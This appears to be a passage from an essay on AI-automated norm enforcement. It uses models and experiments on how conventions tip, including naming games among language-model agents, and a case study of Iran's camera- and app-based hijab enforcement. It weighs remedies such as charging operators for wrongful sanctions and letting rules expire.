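A sanctioner also has to know which violations people would let pass. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a norm and asked people how observers would feel and respond. They varied the violator's gender and how close the observer was to the violator. Six language models predicted sanctions in cases where people expected observers to do nothing. The models' predictions also matched people's less well when the observer was more distant from the violator.

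This is compatible with the finding that models prefer rewards, because choosing how to play a game is a different task from predicting how people will react. If an operator told a system to respond as the community would, the system might be much stricter than the community. The system could correctly identify a child's chalk drawing on the sidewalk and still be wrong to fine the parents. A more accurate camera wouldn't prevent this kind of error, which would probably be most common among strangers, where people are least able to enforce norms themselves.

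Abbink and colleagues' ratings weakly suggest that people take sanctions as a sign of what others disapprove of. If they do, residents who see a machine fine their neighbors for chalk drawings might conclude that most people on the street object to the drawings.

### Who pays for mistakes

As models get cheaper, the operator saves money, but innocent residents may lose as much as before. In the example with 1,000 acts a day, suppose the operator hears no appeals, keeps no fines, and values enforcement of the norm at 30 a day. If checks cost 50 a day, it doesn't enforce the norm. If the cost falls to 5, it turns the system on and gains 25 a day, while innocent residents lose 200. Cheaper AI then makes the group poorer, even if the norm itself is harmless.

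Making all enforcement more expensive would prevent this but would also discourage enforcing useful norms. A better remedy is to charge the operator for its mistakes. If the operator had to pay 4 to every person it wrongly sanctioned, it would turn the system on only if it expected no more than about six wrongful sanctions a day, or 0.6 percent of compliant acts. Even below that rate, it would have a reason to keep improving its cameras and models.

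Residents would still need a fair and easy way to appeal, because the operator pays only for mistakes that are discovered. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a mistake. If the written rule forbids brown doors, a fine for having one is correct, and the operator owes nothing even if every resident now prefers brown.

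## Could a norm enforced by AI still be changed?

When neighbors enforce a norm, it can weaken for years and then collapse within weeks. Each resident who stops shunning owners of brown doors makes a brown door less risky for the next person, until the expected penalty drops below what an ordinary resident gains by repainting. After that, even people who never minded green have a reason to repaint.

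### Hidden doubts and sudden shifts

People often hide what they think of a norm, so it is hard to tell when the norm is close to collapse. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies*. People under social pressure claim to want what they think others want, and each has a level of pressure below which they stop pretending.

Ten neighbors might all have green doors and say they like green, but privately want brown. Suppose the first will repaint whatever the others do, the second will repaint once one neighbor has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten doors then end up brown. But if the second neighbor instead waits until two others have repainted, only the first door changes. An observer couldn't tell these two streets apart before anyone repaints, because the doors and what people say about them are the same on both.

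In 1993, another economist, Peyton Young, modeled how often groups move from one convention to another. People in his model mostly do whatever works best given what they have recently seen others do, but occasionally do something else, by mistake or as an experiment. A convention can last a very long time, until enough people happen to deviate at once and the rest follow.

In a simplified version of this model, with invented payoffs, two people who meet get 1 each if both follow the old convention, 2 each if both follow a new one, and nothing if they differ. The new convention is the better choice once more than a third of people follow it. A group that had adopted it would go back only if more than two-thirds deviated. In a group of 20, it takes seven deviations to start the switch to the new convention but fourteen to reverse it, so the better convention has an advantage.

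That advantage helps little if people rarely deviate. When each person deviates a tenth of the time, seven or more of the 20 do so together about once in 420 rounds. If sanctions halve that rate, this happens about once in 29,000 rounds, which makes the improvement about 70 times rarer. This supports the earlier worry that wide coverage would stop people from discovering better norms, at least for norms that work only if many people switch together.

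### What a committed minority can do

A norm can change without chance deviations if some members of the group deviate on purpose. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many such people it takes to change a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own and their partners' choices, and weren't told the size of their group. Every group soon settled on a single name.

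The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five of the groups, the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the members, and on average only 6 percent of the other players used the new name in the last round. In the other five, they made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the other players switched in every group. In one pair of groups, one more confederate made the difference between failure and success.

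A quarter is enough because players had to judge from the people they had met. A player who knew what everyone was doing would switch only once half the group had. Centola and colleagues modeled players as choosing whatever would have worked best with their last 12 or so partners. If 25 percent of partners use the new name, about one player in 70 will by chance have met a majority of such partners in the last 12 rounds. If 15 percent use it, about one in 1,500 will. Everyone who switches makes such a majority more likely for the others. Longer memories raise the threshold, but in the model it stays well below half even when players remember more than 100 encounters.

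Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 percent to hold everywhere. Players had no attachment to the names, whereas people can care deeply about a real norm. But when they added a bias toward the established convention to their model, the minority had to be only slightly larger to change it.

Their result also isn't evidence that groups move toward better norms, because the names were equally good and one arbitrary convention replaced another. A committed quarter of a group might overturn a useful norm in the same way. The researchers mention claims that the Chinese government gives people incentives to join online discussions anonymously and steer those discussions away from grievances. AI accounts could make such a minority much cheaper to assemble.

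### Conventions among language models

How easily a group's conventions change may depend on which models its AI agents run on. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language models play a similar naming game, usually with 24 agents choosing among ten letters. An agent gained 100 points when its letter matched its partner's and lost 50 when it didn't. It could see its last five interactions, but its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, all four models tested converged on a shared letter, three of them within about 15 rounds.

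When agents chose between Q and M, none of the models showed a significant preference on the first move, but groups settled on M more often. The bias came from how agents responded to their early successes and failures, so testing one agent before deployment would not have revealed it. An agent running on Llama 3.1 almost always repeated its letter if its first attempt matched its partner's, and almost always switched if it didn't. By the third interaction, a mix of successes and failures no longer affected the two letters equally, and M had an advantage.

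Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents, which always used the other letter. In groups running on Llama 3, a committed minority of 2 percent, or one agent in 48, could overturn the weaker convention. In groups running on Llama 2, overturning the stronger convention took 67 percent. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

These were older models choosing between meaningless letters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems or norms people care about. But neither letter was better, so merit can't explain the differences. If a city replaced the model behind its AI agents, some of its conventions might become much easier or harder to change without anyone intending it.

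Neither experiment included an enforcer who punished people for using the new name. With Ashery and colleagues' payoffs, an agent that maximized its points would switch when more than half of its partners had switched. If an enforcer deducted an average of 60 points per round from agents using the new name, switching would earn more points only when more than 70 percent of partners used it. If the average deduction were 150 points, switching would never earn more.

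### One norm under three enforcers

The next comparison also uses invented numbers. Dropping a norm gains a person 2, and a certain sanction costs him 4. The group can have one of three enforcers:

- Its own members, who punish violations as long as they follow the norm and stop once they drop it.
- A machine with 60 percent coverage and a fixed rule.
- A machine with 60 percent coverage that enforces whatever most people do.

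No people punish when a machine does. The table shows the expected penalty for dropping the norm.

| Share who have dropped the norm | Human sanctioners | Machine with a fixed rule | Machine that follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |

When humans enforce a norm, people benefit from dropping it once fewer than half still punish violations. Humans punish more harshly than AI at first, so the earliest violators lose more, but each of them reduces how much everyone else would lose by violating the norm.

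With a fixed rule, the penalty stays at 2.4, so breaking the norm always leaves a person 0.4 worse off, even if nobody believes in it anymore. In a real group, some people would gain more than others from breaking it. A resident who gained 3 from a brown door would repaint and accept the penalty. His neighbors might see that brown looks fine, but his door would no longer lower their expected penalty. The number of brown doors would then depend on how many residents gained more than 2.4.

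If the machine enforces whichever norm the majority follows, the old norm lasts until more than half the group has dropped it, and each person who drops it loses 0.4 per round until then. After that, the machine might stop penalizing people, or it might start penalizing those who still follow the old norm. A committed quarter of the group was enough to change the norm in Centola and colleagues' experiment, but here it would not change the penalty.

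People who could coordinate could change the norm much more easily. If 51 of 100 households repainted on the same weekend and the system updated its rule every month, they would face at most a month of charges. But they would first have to find one another, which is hard when people hide their preferences.

A fixed penalty of 2.4 also requires an operator that can sanction any number of people, but some sanctions need staff and space. Suppose a city tows violators' cars and can tow 200 a day. With 300 violations a day, it tows two-thirds of the violators' cars, and the expected penalty is about 2.7. With 1,000 violations, the expected penalty is 0.8. Once there are more than 400 violations a day, a person who gains 2 from violating the norm gains more than the expected penalty, so the norm has a tipping point again, however good the cameras are. A fine that the operator deducts from people's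 accounts has no such limit.

### Who can amend the rule

Persuading whoever can edit a fixed rule may be quicker than waiting for enough people to abandon a norm. A housing association could permit brown doors in one evening, while neighbors who enforced the norm themselves might take years to learn that most of them were tired of it.

But the association could also forbid blue curtains that same evening, without needing any residents to enforce the ban. Automated enforcement therefore makes norms easier for the operator to change and harder for everyone else.

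The operator may also have little reason to reconsider, because compliance is nearly perfect, few people complain, and the system runs without attention. Residents can still vote, complain, move away or protest, but how well the rule serves them will depend on whether any of these affects the operator. If the operator had set out to make the rule permanent, as in the institutions that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, all of these might fail.

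### Keeping a rule open to change

An operator could give every rule an expiration date, so that it lapses unless the group renews it. Suppose the group votes every five years, and a useful rule has a 95 percent chance of winning each vote while a harmful one has a 50 percent chance. A rule must win ten votes in a row to last 50 years, so the harmful rule has about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving, but the useful rule has only about a 60 percent chance. Reviews also take time, and if people stop paying attention, they renew every rule, including the harmful ones.

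The operator could instead tie the rule to what people say they want in an anonymous survey. On the street of green doors, the survey would show whether residents want the doors green, which the camera couldn't detect. Publishing the result might itself help where people misjudge one another's views, as they did with Colombia's "toad" norm.

Ticking a box on a survey takes less conviction than shunning a neighbor, so a rule might survive on the support of people who hardly care about it. They could easily outvote the few households it burdens. Respondents also may not trust a promise of anonymity, and someone who wanted to keep the rule could submit fake responses.

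Exempting some areas from enforcement would let people try alternatives and give the operator evidence undistorted by its charges. For door colors, exempting one block in 20 would do almost no harm. For a rule against dumping garbage, the residents of the exempt block would suffer, and people from the other 19 might drive there to dump. Rotating the exemption would spread the harm, but residents would have less time to see how an alternative works.

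Another option is to divide enforcement among several independent operators. Suppose three operators each detect a different 20 percent of violations. Together they impose the same expected penalty of 2.4, but if one of them drops the rule, the penalty falls to 1.6 and breaking the rule becomes worthwhile. Residents who wanted to end the rule would need to persuade only one operator. That helps if the rule is harmful, but one careless or corrupt operator could also end a useful rule. Three sets of cameras would also cost more than one, and the operators wouldn't be very independent if they all used the same model and copied its default settings.

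The best choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Exemptions suit norms whose violations do little damage, because people can learn from the exemptions at little risk. For a rule that protects people from serious harm, an expiration date with plenty of warning is safer, because the rule stays in force while the group decides.

### Hijab enforcement in Iran

Iran has tried to use technology to enforce a norm that many people reject, the legal requirement that women cover their hair and dress modestly. In September 2022, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini died after the morality police detained her for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the protests that followed. But according to AP's *Iran hesitant to enforce mandatory headscarf law as war and economic pressures mount*, the authorities then eased enforcement to keep the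 peace.

They also looked for ways to enforce the law without confronting women in the street. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) describes one of these, a mobile app called Nazer. Police officers and people the state has vetted can report an uncovered woman in a car by entering the license plate, time and place. The app flags the car for the police and texts the registered owner, warning that the police will impound the car if the owner ignores the message. In September 2024, the authorities extended the app to taxis, ambulances and public transport. The UN investigators also found that the state had used drones to watch for uncovered women, and they cited reports of facial recognition software at the gate of a university in Tehran.

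The system grew in 2025. The UN Human Rights Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) mention a plan for 15,000 more cameras in Tehran. The investigators had credible information that authorities in Isfahan were combining cameras with card readers and devices that identify nearby phones. In May 2025, the police texted one woman that they had identified her without a hijab for the fifth time. She had 48 hours to arrange to have her car impounded for two weeks. Some women received warnings when they hadn't left home, and other warnings went to male relatives.

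This falls well short of an automated sanctioner. Software handled records and warnings, but with Nazer a person still had to spot the woman, and police had to impound the car if she didn't bring it in. Other sanctions needed even more people. The authorities closed more than 50 cafés, restaurants, shops and wedding halls between late June and early September 2025 for serving women without the hijab. Like moralists, they punished people for failing to enforce the norm.

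Widespread compliance didn't return, and the UN investigators found that many women across Iran continued to refuse the hijab in public. Kaviani reported in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that by mid-2026 the patrols had largely disappeared and uncovered hair was common, although change was uneven. In *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab*, Karimi and Lister described widespread defiance in August 2026, especially among young women, alongside sporadic enforcement. Penalties could still be brutal. In June, a court sentenced the singer Parastoo Ahmadi and eight colleagues to 74 lashes each over a livestreamed performance in which she appeared with bare shoulders and uncovered hair.

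Many women therefore broke the norm at considerable risk to themselves. A model in which people weigh only their own gains and penalties does not account for this, and automated enforcement might also provoke more resistance than such a model predicts. But nobody has published the share of violations that led to a sanction. If that share was small, the expected penalty may have been too low to change behavior much, and Iran's experience would be weak evidence about a system with 60 percent coverage. The number of women involved may also have exceeded what the police could handle, as in the example of the city that can tow only 200 cars.

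The written law changed much less than behavior did. Parliament passed a harsher law that provided for more surveillance and for prison terms of up to ten years, but the Supreme National Security Council suspended it in December 2024. In May 2025, the speaker of parliament said the council had told parliament not to bring it into force. The older law still lets the police arrest women, and hard-liners want them to use it. In September 2026, the politician Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, whose son-in-law is the supreme leader, said wartime conditions prevented the authorities from acting on headscarves as they should. An activist in Tehran told AP that the authorities were afraid of protests.

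Women couldn't repeal the law, but the risk of another uprising affected the people who decided how strictly to enforce it. The war may have mattered as much as the defiance, and enforcement could tighten again when the war ends. Pressure has already moved toward workplaces, businesses and everyday services, according to Fakti.bg's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads*, and some women say clinics and banks have turned them away.

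Those refusals could be much easier to automate than street patrols. A bank's software could check a customer's record and block her account without an officer confronting her. Police time would no longer limit enforcement, and there would be fewer street clashes like those that helped set off the 2022 protests. But leaders would still fear protests by women who had lost access to their money.
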